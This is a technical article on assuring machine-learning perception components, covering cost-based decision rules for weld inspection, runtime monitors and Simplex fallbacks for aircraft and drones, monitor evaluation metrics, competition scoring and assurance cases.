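Suppose a weld has a 2% chance of being defective and the component estimates this correctly. The expected cost is 20.4 for UNKNOWN and 60.4 for OK, so the weld goes to the operator. If blur lowers the estimate to 0.5% without changing the weld, the calculated costs become 20.1 for UNKNOWN and 15.4 for OK, so the weld passes unchecked. The true expected cost of passing it is still 60.4, and among 1,000 such welds, about 20 defective ones would pass.

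A robustness test that recorded only labels would miss this, because OK was the most probable label both times. The usual calibration measure, expected calibration error, could miss the problem too, because even a low value of 0.01 is one percentage point, which is more than the whole range in which the component is allowed to output OK.

Engineers therefore have to check calibration near the decision threshold and at each blur level. By the earlier formula for failure-free tests, they need about 455 accepted welds with no defects among them to show, with 95% confidence, that the defect rate in that group is below 0.66%. They can also add a margin by lowering the threshold. If tests show that blur can divide the stated probability by four, lowering the threshold from 0.66% to 0.16% compensates for this but requires more inspections.

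### Combining prediction sets with costs

In *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning* (PHM Society European Conference, 2026), Chen and Zeng tried to make the cost rule less dependent on accurate probabilities. Their method first applies conformal prediction with a separate threshold for each class. If the resulting set contains exactly one label, the component outputs it. If the set contains both labels or neither, a second stage compares the expected costs of OK, KO and UNKNOWN.

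They tested the method with two versions of a small network on 4,552 of the competition's photographs, 100 of which showed defects. The ordinary version found about 50% of the defects. The other, trained with more weight on defects, found about 91%, but its calibration error was more than twice as large (0.023 versus 0.010). The table shows the average cost per weld at the published review cost and at ten times that cost.

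| Decision rule | Weighted network: published / tenfold | Ordinary network: published / tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable label | 7.5 / 7.5 | 33.9 / 33.9 |
| Minimum expected cost | 9.2 / 10.5 | 9.4 / 11.3 |
| Conformal, one threshold | 5.3 / 17.1 | 8.0 / 23.4 |
| Conformal, threshold per class | 5.9 / 17.5 | 8.0 / 15.6 |
| One threshold, then costs | 5.4 / 5.9 | 9.4 / 11.3 |
| Threshold per class, then costs | 5.9 / 6.5 | 9.2 / 9.6 |

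At the published prices, sending every weld to the operator would cost 20.5 per weld, and a perfect component would cost about 1. Using the ordinary network's most probable label therefore cost more than having no component, even though that network was the better calibrated of the two.

At the published costs, the two-stage method did not beat conformal prediction alone on either network. It did better when the cost of review was multiplied by ten. But UNKNOWN then costs at least 200 and KO at most 30, so the second stage never chooses UNKNOWN and labels doubtful welds KO or OK. This saving may not exist at Renault, where the operator is supposed to review welds labelled KO as well.

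The differences between the best rules are also small. With 100 defects in the test, one more miss adds about 0.65 to the average cost, more than the difference between the lowest-cost conformal rule and the two-stage method on the weighted network. Chen and Zeng repeated the experiment 100 times, but they kept the same network and test welds and varied only how they divided and used the calibration data.

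They found that adding temperature scaling to the minimum-cost rule raised costs in all eight scenarios, by 0.63 on average. They suggest that a single correction for all welds mainly suits the sound ones, and that small errors in the probabilities of rare defects lead to high costs.

The conformal guarantee covers only the first stage, not the final label. The thresholds were set using about half of the 49 defective welds in the calibration set, too few to guarantee a miss rate below about 4%. The test welds came from the same collection as the calibration welds, so the results do not show how the method performs under stronger blur.

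### Handing control to a backup

For continuous control, the usual solution is the Simplex architecture. It combines an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, with a trusted backup controller and a monitor that switches between them. The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement, according to *Certified Control* (2021). Its complex main controller runs alongside a secondary controller, which is based on the control laws of the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within the limits of that design.

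*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, keeps Simplex as the basis for assuring learned controllers. The backup controller does not have to do everything the advanced controller can. For example, a backup for a taxiing aircraft could just stop it.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover. If *d* is the remaining distance to a safety limit, *v* the speed towards it and *r* the further distance covered while the backup recovers, the condition is:

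*d* > *v* × (detection time + switching time) + *r*

Real-time reachability can check this in operation by calculating the states the system could reach in the near future. If the advanced controller could take the system somewhere from which the backup could not recover, the monitor switches to the backup before that happens. The calculation has to finish within the time available. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use case.

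Engineers disagree about how much they need to prove about the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches. In one, engineers verify the backup, the monitor and the switch thoroughly before deployment. In the other, they assume nothing about the backup, so the system checks each planned trajectory during operation and can always return to the most recent one it found safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that such checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented collisions.

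The architecture can also correct a command instead of replacing the controller. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes an aircraft in which a filter replaces an unsafe command from the neural network with the closest safe one. A separate monitor transfers control to a human safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds its limits or the pilot asks for control.

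All of these designs depend on knowing the system's current state. If the learned component estimates that state, as in runway detection, a proof about the controllers does not help when the estimate is wrong, so the monitor needs another source of information.

### Two monitors for a taxiing aircraft

In aircraft taxiing, for example, a network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline, and a conventional controller steers accordingly. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace system that checks the aircraft's position with satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. The system selects the source with the lowest estimated error and predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked now.

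The system then issues one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often. To test the design, the engineers used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and tested at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. The monitor intervened both times to keep the aircraft safe. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but they do not establish a failure rate.

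For the same task, He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (2022), combine two tools. SYSAI runs simulations to find the conditions in which the network fails, and R2U2 checks for those conditions in operation. The aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the centreline in about half of the simulation runs, which began from varied positions and headings. With the 40-foot limit, performance was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were too dark, and later ones contained the aircraft's own shadow.

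SYSAI also found that dirt on the lens was harmless in many parts of the image but dangerous near the horizon and the front wheel. R2U2 therefore compares the position of the dirt with a map of these regions, so a harmless spot does not shut the network down.

R2U2 tolerates some bad readings without raising an alarm. If a monitor took ten readings a second and 1% were false alarms, it would interrupt the aircraft about every 10 seconds. He et al. give rules that tolerate heading estimates outside ±10 degrees for less than 2 seconds, allow at most three such lapses in 20 seconds, and raise an alarm if a large heading error lasts more than 10 seconds.

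Waiting reduces false alarms but uses up the distance needed for recovery. At 5 metres per second, the highest speed the rules allow, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline drifts sideways by 0.87 metres every second. After 10 seconds it has drifted 8.7 metres, which leaves 3.5 metres of a 40-foot (12.2-metre) limit and exceeds the 5-metre limit used in some other taxiing studies. Engineers should therefore calculate the longest safe delay first and then find out how many false alarms it can filter out.

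### Predicting a violation

A monitor that predicts violations leaves more time to respond. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, trained models to forecast a safety metric. For taxiing, the metric was the aircraft's distance from the centreline minus 5 metres, so a value of zero or more was a violation. The forecaster uses the metric's recent history, the network's recent outputs and conditions such as cloud cover. It predicts a range of values, and the monitor can use the upper end for a more conservative warning.

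In many of the 1,996 simulated taxi runs, each about 200 seconds long, the network followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one. A monitor that checks only for erratic outputs could miss this failure, because the outputs may be steady. Of four forecasting models, the Temporal Fusion Transformer was the most accurate for taxiing. Its normalised error for the median forecast of distance was 0.012, compared with 0.030 to 0.062 for the others. Heading was much harder to forecast, with an error of 0.379. On a far smaller set of driving data, the same model was best only at the upper end of the range, which matters most for safety.

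Sharifi and colleagues forecast 3 seconds ahead because a person needs at least that long to take control of a vehicle travelling at 30 miles per hour. But this leaves no time for the recovery, so a real system would need a longer forecast or a faster, automatic fallback. The method also needs the aircraft's true recent distance from the centreline. A simulator provides this exactly, but a real aircraft would need a reliable position sensor that does not depend on the network.

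When the monitor can't observe the true state, it can estimate the risk from noisy observations. One tool for this is a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves between unseen states with certain probabilities. Engineers estimate these probabilities from simulations, so rare movements have little data behind them. In Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, each probability is a range that narrows as data accumulates, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any model within those ranges allows:

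risk = max over models *H* of Pr_H(violation within *h* steps | observations)

Suppose a ground vehicle reached a certain position five times in simulation and never turned onto the runway. An ordinary model would put the chance of a turn at zero, while the robust one might allow any chance up to 40% and calculate the landing risk from that range. Its risk estimate is never lower than an ideal monitor's if the true probabilities lie within the model's ranges and the model includes all the relevant states.

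In a test with two moving robots, the ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the robust model almost never did. In a similar test, robust estimates took 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary model, but were still fast enough for ten checks a second. The robust method did less well when Skurka and colleagues left out some of the system's variables, and in one such test it sometimes underestimated the risk. On the largest airport-landing models, no method came close to the ideal monitor.

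### When the response fails

Some systems have no safe fallback. Cofer questions whether engineers can always define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. If the fallback is likely to fail whenever the system needs it, even a perfect alarm adds little safety. Designers then have to change the operation to keep a safe option available, for example by limiting a vehicle's speed so that it can stop within the distance its sensors cover. Even stopping is not always safe, since an aircraft halted on a runway may be in another aircraft's way.

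Alarms can also flicker, so that control passes rapidly back and forth. In the traditional Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently after a switch, which prevents flicker but gives up the advanced controller's performance. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a way to switch back and retrained the neural controller during operation to correct the behaviour that had caused the switch. They tried this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. In a critical system, each retraining would also require repeating the calibration and monitor tests. A simpler remedy for flicker is to use different thresholds for starting and ending an alarm. For example, one of the taxiing rules starts an alarm when the heading error exceeds 10 degrees and ends it only when the error falls to 8.

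A human fallback can fail when the operator is overloaded or stops paying attention. In one of Chen and Zeng's tests with tenfold review costs, conformal prediction sent about 290 of the 4,552 welds to the operator. At most 15 of those could have been defective, so at least 94% of the reviews would have found nothing wrong. An operator who sees so few defects may start to approve welds without looking closely.

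The published cost matrix does not allow for operators missing defects in the welds referred to them. If the operator passes 10% of the defective welds labelled UNKNOWN, at a cost of 3,000 each, the expected cost of that label rises from 20 + 21*p* to about 20 + 317*p*. KO then becomes the cheapest label when *p* exceeds about 3.1%, instead of 40.7%, provided the plant still catches every defective weld labelled KO. Engineers should therefore measure how often operators find defects in referred welds, for example by adding welds known to be defective to the queue.

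Military aircraft limit unwanted interventions in a different way. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes Auto GCAS, an automatic system without machine learning that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. It takes control only after a human pilot would have acted, so it rarely disrupts a mission. This works only if the automatic manoeuvre can still succeed that late.

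The fallback may also rely on the sensor that has failed. Most aircraft carry three or four copies of critical equipment and compare them by voting. This can identify a broken unit, but three cameras in the same fog may all be wrong. Different kinds of sensor are safer, although they can still share errors. In the Collins system, image processing can reset the satellite-based position, and the inertial estimate starts from whichever of the two is better. If image processing finds the wrong line, the error could spread to all three sources. Dead reckoning, which calculates position from speed and direction, can work without the camera, but it needs a correct starting point and its errors grow with time. To find such dependencies, engineers can disable or disturb each sensor in turn and check that the alarm and the fallback still work.

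## Testing the assembled component

Disabling sensors one at a time shows how the parts of a system depend on each other. The assembled ML component needs similar tests, because a monitor that detects more errors does not always make the system safer. Its extra alarms may come too late to act on, or may trigger a fallback that is more dangerous than the output it replaces.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

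Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures that compare a system with and without its monitor. They give each output two values. The safety return, *S*, adds up how safe the system is from that moment until the end of the operation. The mission return, *M*, adds up its progress towards its goal over the same period. The measures are averages over the operating domain:

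safety gain = average of [ *S*(model with monitor) − *S*(model alone) ]

residual hazard = average of [ *S*(perfect model) − *S*(model with monitor) ]

availability cost = average of [ *M*(model alone) − *M*(model with monitor) ]

Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, and residual hazard is the hazard that remains. Their sum is the hazard of the model without a monitor, so a large safety gain may only mean that the model was hazardous to begin with. Availability cost is needed because, as Bensalem and colleagues point out, a monitor that rejects every output makes any network safe but useless.

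In the simplest version, accepting a wrong output loses one unit of safety and rejecting a correct one loses one unit of mission, so each of the three measures is a share of the outputs. The invented example below uses 10,000 outputs from each of two models. For both models, the monitor rejects 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones.

| Component | Errors caught (safety gain) | Errors missed (residual hazard) | Correct outputs rejected (availability cost) |
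|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Model A with monitor | 400 | 100 | 950 |
| Model B alone | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Model B with monitor | 40 | 10 | 995 |

The monitor rejects about 2.4 correct outputs for every error it catches with model A, and about 25 with model B. Model B alone lets through half as many errors as model A with the monitor, so a team with model A would gain more from improving the model than from adding the monitor.

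The AUROC does not account for how often errors occur or how serious they are, so it can be identical for two models that differ in both. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a road-sign classifier, for which reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30 is much worse than reading a limit of 30 as 20.

The table also assumes that rejecting an output is harmless. If the fallback instead fails in 5% of uses, model B's 1,035 rejections cause about 52 dangerous outcomes, in addition to the 10 missed errors. The total is about 62, compared with 50 without the monitor, so the safety gain is negative. With model A, the same monitor and fallback would still cut dangerous outcomes from 500 to about 168.

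Engineers should also compare each monitor with random rejection. Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors on a small image classifier, using images with altered brightness. The classifier was wrong on about 32.5% of these images. The first monitor, which used the classifier's internal features, rejected 22.8% of images and had a safety gain of 7.4%, meaning that it caught errors on 7.4% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught as many. The second monitor, which used features from a separate autoencoder, had a safety gain of 18.4%, compared with about 15.8% for random rejection at the same rate. This advantage was small, and the monitor also rejected correct outputs on 30.4% of images.

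### From wrong outputs to accidents

Counting wrong outputs is easier than calculating their consequences, but the two can give very different results. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose emergency brake engaged if its pedestrian detector found someone in its path. In the scenario, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. A monitor checked the image's contrast and whether detected objects appeared implausibly between frames, and any alarm stopped the car. The researchers ran the scenario 53 times with 12 kinds of image disturbance, most at several strengths.

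| What the evaluation counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of the detector's per-frame errors and raised false alarms on only 6.5% of frames. But it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80%. One reason for the lost driving time is that each run had 220 frames and ended when the car stopped, so a single early false alarm lost all the remaining frames. A car that could slow down and then continue would lose less. The accident figures are also uncertain because accidents happened in only about eight runs, and preventing four of eight is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 16% to 84%.

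Later studies often use the same three measures but don't analyze the consequences as fully. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them to benchmark a fuzzy-logic monitor and counts unnecessary interventions as lost availability. For runway detection, Dario and colleagues simplify the measures by treating each image independently, and note that evaluating combined monitors will require a broader set of metrics.

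Their results also depend on how they define an error. They count a detection as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true outlines is at least 70% of the area the two cover together, whereas the usual requirement is 50%. A looser definition would lower the model's error rate and count more of the monitor's rejections as false alarms. Engineers should therefore base this threshold on the position error the landing system can tolerate.

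### Landing a drone in a city

An early system-level test concerned a drone that must make an emergency landing in a city. In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) compared their design with the default response, which is to stop the motors and open a parachute wherever the drone is.

The system takes one photograph from a height of about 50 metres. A neural network labels every pixel as road, building, tree, person or one of four other categories. Processing the full image would take about a minute, so the network works on a smaller version. The software then looks for areas at least 2 metres in radius that contain no road, car or building, and ranks them from least to most dangerous. The monitor checks the candidates in that order until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone opens its parachute on the spot.

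The basic monitor runs the network again on a full-resolution patch around the candidate and rejects the area if it finds a forbidden pixel. The researchers tried two additions. One treats a pixel as unsafe if the network's output is ambiguous between a safe and an unsafe category. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network ten times with random parts switched off to measure how much its outputs vary.

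The monitors were tested on 70 images, first unaltered and then with each of five disturbances. Safety was measured by giving each landing area a hazard score, which was 1 if the area contained any forbidden pixel and between 0 and 0.5 otherwise. The last two columns show how much each monitor lowered the average hazard score of the chosen area.

| Disturbance | Unsafe areas rejected: basic / with both additions | Safe areas rejected: basic / with both additions | Hazard reduction: basic | Hazard reduction: with both additions |
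|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% / 91% | 11% / 21% | 0.144 | 0.132 |
| Brightness | 86% / 94% | 17% / 27% | 0.144 | 0.143 |
| Fog | 66% / 81% | 20% / 33% | 0.099 | 0.067 |
| Motion blur | 94% / 97% | 51% / 54% | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Shifted pixels | 70% / 82% | 14% / 27% | 0.134 | 0.053 |
| Pixel trap | 86% / 91% | 17% / 29% | 0.087 | 0.056 |

In every row, the more elaborate monitor rejected more unsafe areas than the basic monitor but reduced the hazard less. It also rejected more safe areas, which can leave the drone with a worse candidate area or only the parachute. With shifted pixels, it had a better F1 score (a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms), yet it reduced the hazard by less than half as much. It added 24 to 47 seconds per image, compared with 0.5 to 2.6 seconds for the basic monitor.

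Most of these differences are small for a test of 70 images. If one landing area changes from forbidden to harmless, the average moves by 0.014, so the difference on unaltered images could come from a single image. The result for shifted pixels is more reliable. The test may also have been unfair to Monte Carlo dropout, because the network had only two dropout layers, which the method relies on.

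Even without a monitor, the landing system reduced the average hazard by 0.32 to 0.52 compared with the parachute, a larger reduction than any monitor added. An assessor who looked only at the monitor would miss this. The average also combines the benefit of avoiding a road with that of choosing grass over trees, so to check a failure budget, engineers would need to count separately how often the drone chose a forbidden area.

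In their paper on the three measures, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues re-evaluated the basic monitor on all 420 images. It rejected 80.5% of unsafe areas but removed only about a third of the hazard in the system's final choices. They attribute the gap to the monitor also rejecting safe areas, which may leave the drone with no other safe option.

### How the weld challenge scores a component

The competition on Renault's welds tests a complete software package, but it scores six attributes separately and adds the scores. The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* specifies the following tests and weights.

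| Attribute | Weight | Test images | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.30 | A representative fifth of the dataset | Cost of the labels, F1 and speed |
| Robustness | 0.25 | Artificially disturbed images of the same kinds of weld | F1 across disturbance levels |
| OOD monitoring | 0.20 | Normal images mixed with real and synthetic unusable ones | AUROC |
| Uncertainty | 0.15 | The same images as for performance | Cost weighted by the stated probabilities, and calibration |
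| Generalization | 0.05 | Types of weld left out of training | Cost of the labels and F1 |
| Drift | 0.05 | Sequences of images that gradually get worse | Cost of the labels and AUROC |

Testers measure robustness by changing the image's blur, brightness, rotation and position. Blur and brightness each count for 30% of the robustness score, and rotation and position for 20% each. The largest shift is 20 pixels both across and down, whatever the image's resolution. This makes the test harder at low resolution, because a 20-pixel shift moves the weld by about 2% of the width of a 960-pixel-wide image, but only about 1% of the width of a 1,920-pixel-wide one.

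F1, which replaced precision as the main measure in June 2025, gives equal weight to a missed defect and a false alarm (a sound weld labelled KO). The cost matrix described earlier weights a missed defect 100 times as heavily as a false alarm. The robustness score, a quarter of the total, therefore doesn't reflect the difference in harm that matters most to Renault.

According to the competition's *FAQ*, the organisers tested OOD monitoring with clear normal images and OOD images with severely poor visibility, which people could easily tell apart. This makes the labels reliable but leaves out the borderline images on which a monitor is most likely to fail. The AUROC also uses only the component's OOD score. A component could therefore get full marks for monitoring an unreadable photograph by giving it a very high OOD score, even if it also labelled the weld OK, which in the factory would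 mean that the operator never looked at it.

The uncertainty test uses only the standard images, so it does not measure calibration under blur. One part of the test calculates the expected cost of choosing a label at random according to the component's stated probabilities. This cost is lowest when all the probability is on the label with the lowest expected cost, so only the calibration part rewards accurate reporting of uncertainty. The protocol is also inconsistent about how to weight calibration, giving defective welds 80% of the weight in the text but 20% in the formula.

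Extra checks can lower the performance score because they take time. The published formula divides that score by 1 + 12 ln(1 + *t*), where *t* is the time in seconds within which the component processes 95% of the images. A component that uses the full twelfth of a second allowed therefore loses almost half of its performance score before rescaling. A component with a second network as a monitor could rank below a faster one even if both meet the production line's time limit.

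The drift test comes closest to testing the assembled component because it measures labels and OOD scores on the same deteriorating sequence, but it counts for only 5% of the total.

### A high score without a monitor

The OOD score is an optional output, so a team could enter a component that has no OOD detection. Suppose such a component were perfect in every other respect. If it got nothing for detection, it would lose all 20 points for OOD monitoring and half of the 5 points for drift:

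30 + 25 + 0 + 15 + 5 + 2.5 = 77.5 out of 100

Giving every image the same OOD score would produce an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. The protocol then rescales each attribute's score, with the aim of giving poor solutions about 10 out of 100 and good ones about 90. A rescaled score of 10 for OOD detection would add 2 points, for a total of about 80. Without rescaling, the total would be nearly 89.

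The organisers checked the formula with invented sets of outputs. A component that always answered UNKNOWN scored about 10, and one that always answered OK scored very low, so the formula penalises both never deciding and accepting every weld. A component with 2.5% to 5% classification errors and 5% detection errors scored about 90. If a component with a similar score labelled 3% of defective welds OK, about 42 defective welds would pass unchecked in every 100,000 welds produced. The score does not show whether Renault could tolerate that many.

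### One score or several

Researchers from the Confiance.ai programme had argued for a single score before the competition. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) address the problem that the attributes have different units and often conflict. Their method arranges the attributes in a tree, measures each one, converts the results to a common scale from 0 to 1 and combines them according to the stakeholders' preferences. This score can then be used to compare designs with different strengths.

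A single weighted score has practical advantages. Someone has to choose between a more accurate component and a more robust one, and publishing the score's weights lets others see and dispute that choice. A competition also needs a ranking, which the score provides. According to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025), the industrial sponsor of these challenges chooses the attributes and metrics, so the score can reflect what the user needs.

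However, the weighted sum assumes that the criteria are independent, which Mattioli and colleagues describe as a major limitation. They suggest the Choquet integral, which can also give weight to combinations of criteria. Suppose robustness and monitoring each have a weight of 0.2 alone but 1 together. A component that scores 0.9 for robustness and 0.1 for monitoring gets 0.1 × 1 + (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.2 = 0.26. One that scores 0.5 for both gets 0.5. A simple average would give each component 0.5.

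The Choquet integral makes it harder for a high score on one attribute to offset a low score on another, but does not necessarily prevent it. A minimum threshold for each attribute would prevent it. If every component needed at least 70 out of 100 for OOD monitoring, the otherwise perfect component without a monitor would fail. RUM keeps many of its metrics separate, which makes weaknesses visible but leaves users to rank the components themselves.

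Minimum thresholds are better than a weighted total for deciding whether to deploy a component. Engineers can still use a total to rank the components that pass. But neither thresholds nor separate metrics can reveal the joint failures described earlier if each attribute is tested on a separate set of images.

*Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, proposes a single metric for both OOD detection and performance on familiar data. Such a metric is more useful for assessing safety if it also records whether the system took the right action on each input.

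The association reports that the competition's aggregate score rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions, but its summary gives no scores for the separate attributes. The total alone is not enough to judge a component, because one that scored zero on uncertainty and perfectly on everything else would also get 85. CEA-List's *Awards and distinctions* (2025) records that the institute came third, but does not describe the design of its entry.

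IRT SystemX's *Terms & Conditions* required prizewinners to agree to publish their code, which would let others measure the attributes separately. The rules also allowed five submissions a day and showed entrants their global score throughout the development phase. Repeated feedback lets entrants adapt to the test images as well as to the task. An assessor should therefore test a winning component again on new welds.

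### A test plan for the whole component

Before deciding whether to deploy the component, testers should freeze the complete package, including every threshold, and record the system's final action on each input. Renault's engineers could then apply the cost matrix to every test image, including blurred and unfamiliar ones. This would expose a component that raised an alarm but still labelled the weld OK.

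#### Combined stresses

The drone study and the weld challenge's robustness test both apply one disturbance at a time, but in operation problems can occur together. Testers can start with four groups of images: familiar and clear, familiar but disturbed, unfamiliar but clear, and unfamiliar and disturbed. For the welds, the last group could include a blurred photograph of a seam with an oily rag across it. An autoencoder might detect the rag in a sharp image but miss it in a blurred one, because blur removes the detail that is hard to reconstruct.

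Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, recommend testing a monitor against every threat that the safety analysis identifies. Different threats need different responses. A backup sensor may help when the camera is faulty, but not when the model was trained only on upright trucks and the camera shows an overturned one. If an object belongs to no class in the model's training data, the fallback must not depend on getting a better answer from the same model. Because a fallback may work for one threat and not another, each test should continue until the fallback has finished.

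Engineers can rarely test every combination of problems. They can prioritize problems that share a cause, such as darkness and noise in images when a lamp is failing, and pairs that weaken both the model and the monitor.

#### Removing one part at a time

Testers can find out what each part contributes by switching it off and repeating the same tests. In the runway experiment, removing the OOD monitor from the set of three raised missed errors by about 2 percentage points but cut wrongly rejected outputs by about 11 points. Whether the monitor is worth keeping depends on the failure budget.

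How much a monitor adds also depends on the test conditions. In Dario and colleagues' tests with medium frosted blur, adding the OMS monitor to the OOD monitor nearly doubled the errors caught, to 11.2% of images. Under strong noise, it added nothing because the OOD monitor already rejected every image, so testing only with noise would have missed the OMS monitor's benefit.

Removing a monitor usually makes more outputs available, so testers should also compare the versions after adjusting the remaining thresholds to give equal availability. It is also useful to test replacing the monitor with random rejection at the same rate, and replacing the whole ML component with the existing procedure. That procedure is the parachute for the drone, and an operator who inspects every weld for Renault.

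#### Results for each operating condition

As with the failure budget, testers should report all three measures for each condition and weight each result by how often the condition occurs. The weld challenge's OOD test uses a balanced mix of normal and unusable images, which is efficient for comparing detectors. The production line will have a different mix, so rates from the test do not directly predict the number of alarms or missed defects there.

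Simulation allows a fairer comparison for systems that move. Testers can run the same scenario from the same position with and without the monitor, so that differences in traffic or weather do not affect the result. They should let each run continue after the first alarm if the real system would keep operating, since both the delay and the recovery affect the outcome.

#### Attacks on the model and monitor together

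Ferreira and colleagues warn that deliberate attacks are likely to fool general-purpose monitors. An attack that targets only the model may still trigger the monitor, which makes the component look safer than it is. Testers therefore have to look for a disturbance *δ* that meets both conditions:

*f*(*x* + *δ*) is wrong and *m*(*x* + *δ*) = 0, with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *f* is the model, *m* = 0 means that the monitor accepts the output, and *ε* is the largest disturbance allowed. If the monitor produces a score *s* that is higher for more suspicious inputs, a search algorithm can maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) − *λs*(*x* + *δ*), where *y* is the correct label. The first term rewards model errors and the second rewards avoiding an alarm. Testers should try several values of *λ*, because a search that weights one goal too heavily may fail at the other. If the monitor consists of fixed rules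 that give no gradient, testers can use a search that needs only the component's outputs.

Testers should also run a separate attack to trigger alarms on correct outputs. An opponent who can do this may stop a vehicle or overload an operator with inspections without causing any wrong labels. For both attacks, testers should report the success rate at each disturbance size. Only a certificate that covers the model and the monitor together could rule out these attacks.

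## Arguing the safety case and keeping it valid in service

An assessor with a full set of joint test results still has to decide whether the results justify using the component. Engineers present that justification in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument has to stay valid for as long as the component is in service, even as lenses get dirty, products change and engineers retrain the network.

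### Linking the claims

In 2021 Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building such an argument for a machine-learning component. It has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the component's task, its place in the system and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. **Requirements.** They turn the system's safety requirements into performance and robustness requirements for the model.
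3. **Data.** They show that the data suits those requirements.
4. **Learning.** They justify the choice of model and training method.
5. **Verification.** They test the model against the requirements on data its developers did not use.
6. **Deployment.** They integrate the model, test it in the system and show that the system can cope with its errors.

Each stage has a template argument. Engineers divide a broad claim, such as "the model meets its safety requirements", into narrower claims until test results can support each one directly. They also record the assumptions behind each claim.

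No stage is dedicated to uncertainty estimates, and the monitor belongs to stage 6. A robustness claim from stage 5 can therefore depend on a monitor that nobody has tested yet. Engineers can prevent this by writing each assumption as a reference to another claim in the case. The table outlines this for Renault's weld component, which falls back to the operator.

| Claim | Evidence | Claim it relies on | Warning sign in service |
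|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness: the miss rate stays within its limit up to the tested blur level | Disturbance sweep | The domain monitor rejects stronger blur | Inspectors find accepted images beyond the limit |
| Coverage: prediction sets contain the true label for 99% of defective welds | Calibration set | No undetected shift since calibration | Image statistics move away from those of the calibration set |
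| Monitor: missed errors stay within the failure budget | Joint tests on the model's errors | The operator finds the defects in referred welds | The alarm rate changes suddenly, up or down |
| Fallback: the operator finds those defects | Known defective welds added to the queue | The monitor does not overload the operator | The operator misses more of the added defects |

The claims about the monitor and the fallback rely on each other, so the argument is circular if neither has its own evidence. The engineers can avoid this by agreeing on a limit, for example that the monitor will refer at most 5% of welds to operators, and then testing the monitor against that limit and the operators at that workload.

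One broken assumption can undermine several claims. Suppose Renault replaces a camera with one that sharpens its images automatically. The blur check measures sharp edges, so it now accepts many images that are too blurred to show a crack. The robustness claim no longer applies to those images because they are beyond the tested blur level. The coverage claim fails too, since the calibration set contained no sharpened images. The component labels more defective welds OK, and the operator never sees them.

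Some invented figures show the effect. Of 100,000 welds, 1,400 are defective, and 5% of all photographs are blurred beyond the limit. The network misses 0.5% of defects in photographs within the limit and 30% in those beyond it. With the old camera, the monitor rejected 95% of the badly blurred photographs, and about 8 defective welds got through. With the new camera, it rejects 20%, and about 23 get through. Referrals for blur fall from 4,750 to 1,000, so the change looks like an improvement if only the operator's workload is tracked.

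Linking the claims also shows how much confidence they justify in the conclusion. The chances of error add up, as in the failure budget, so four statistical claims, each with 95% confidence, together support the conclusion with only 80% confidence. A joint test of the whole component avoids much of this loss because it measures the final error rate directly.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, following a written plan. Neither article requires an uncertainty estimate for each output.

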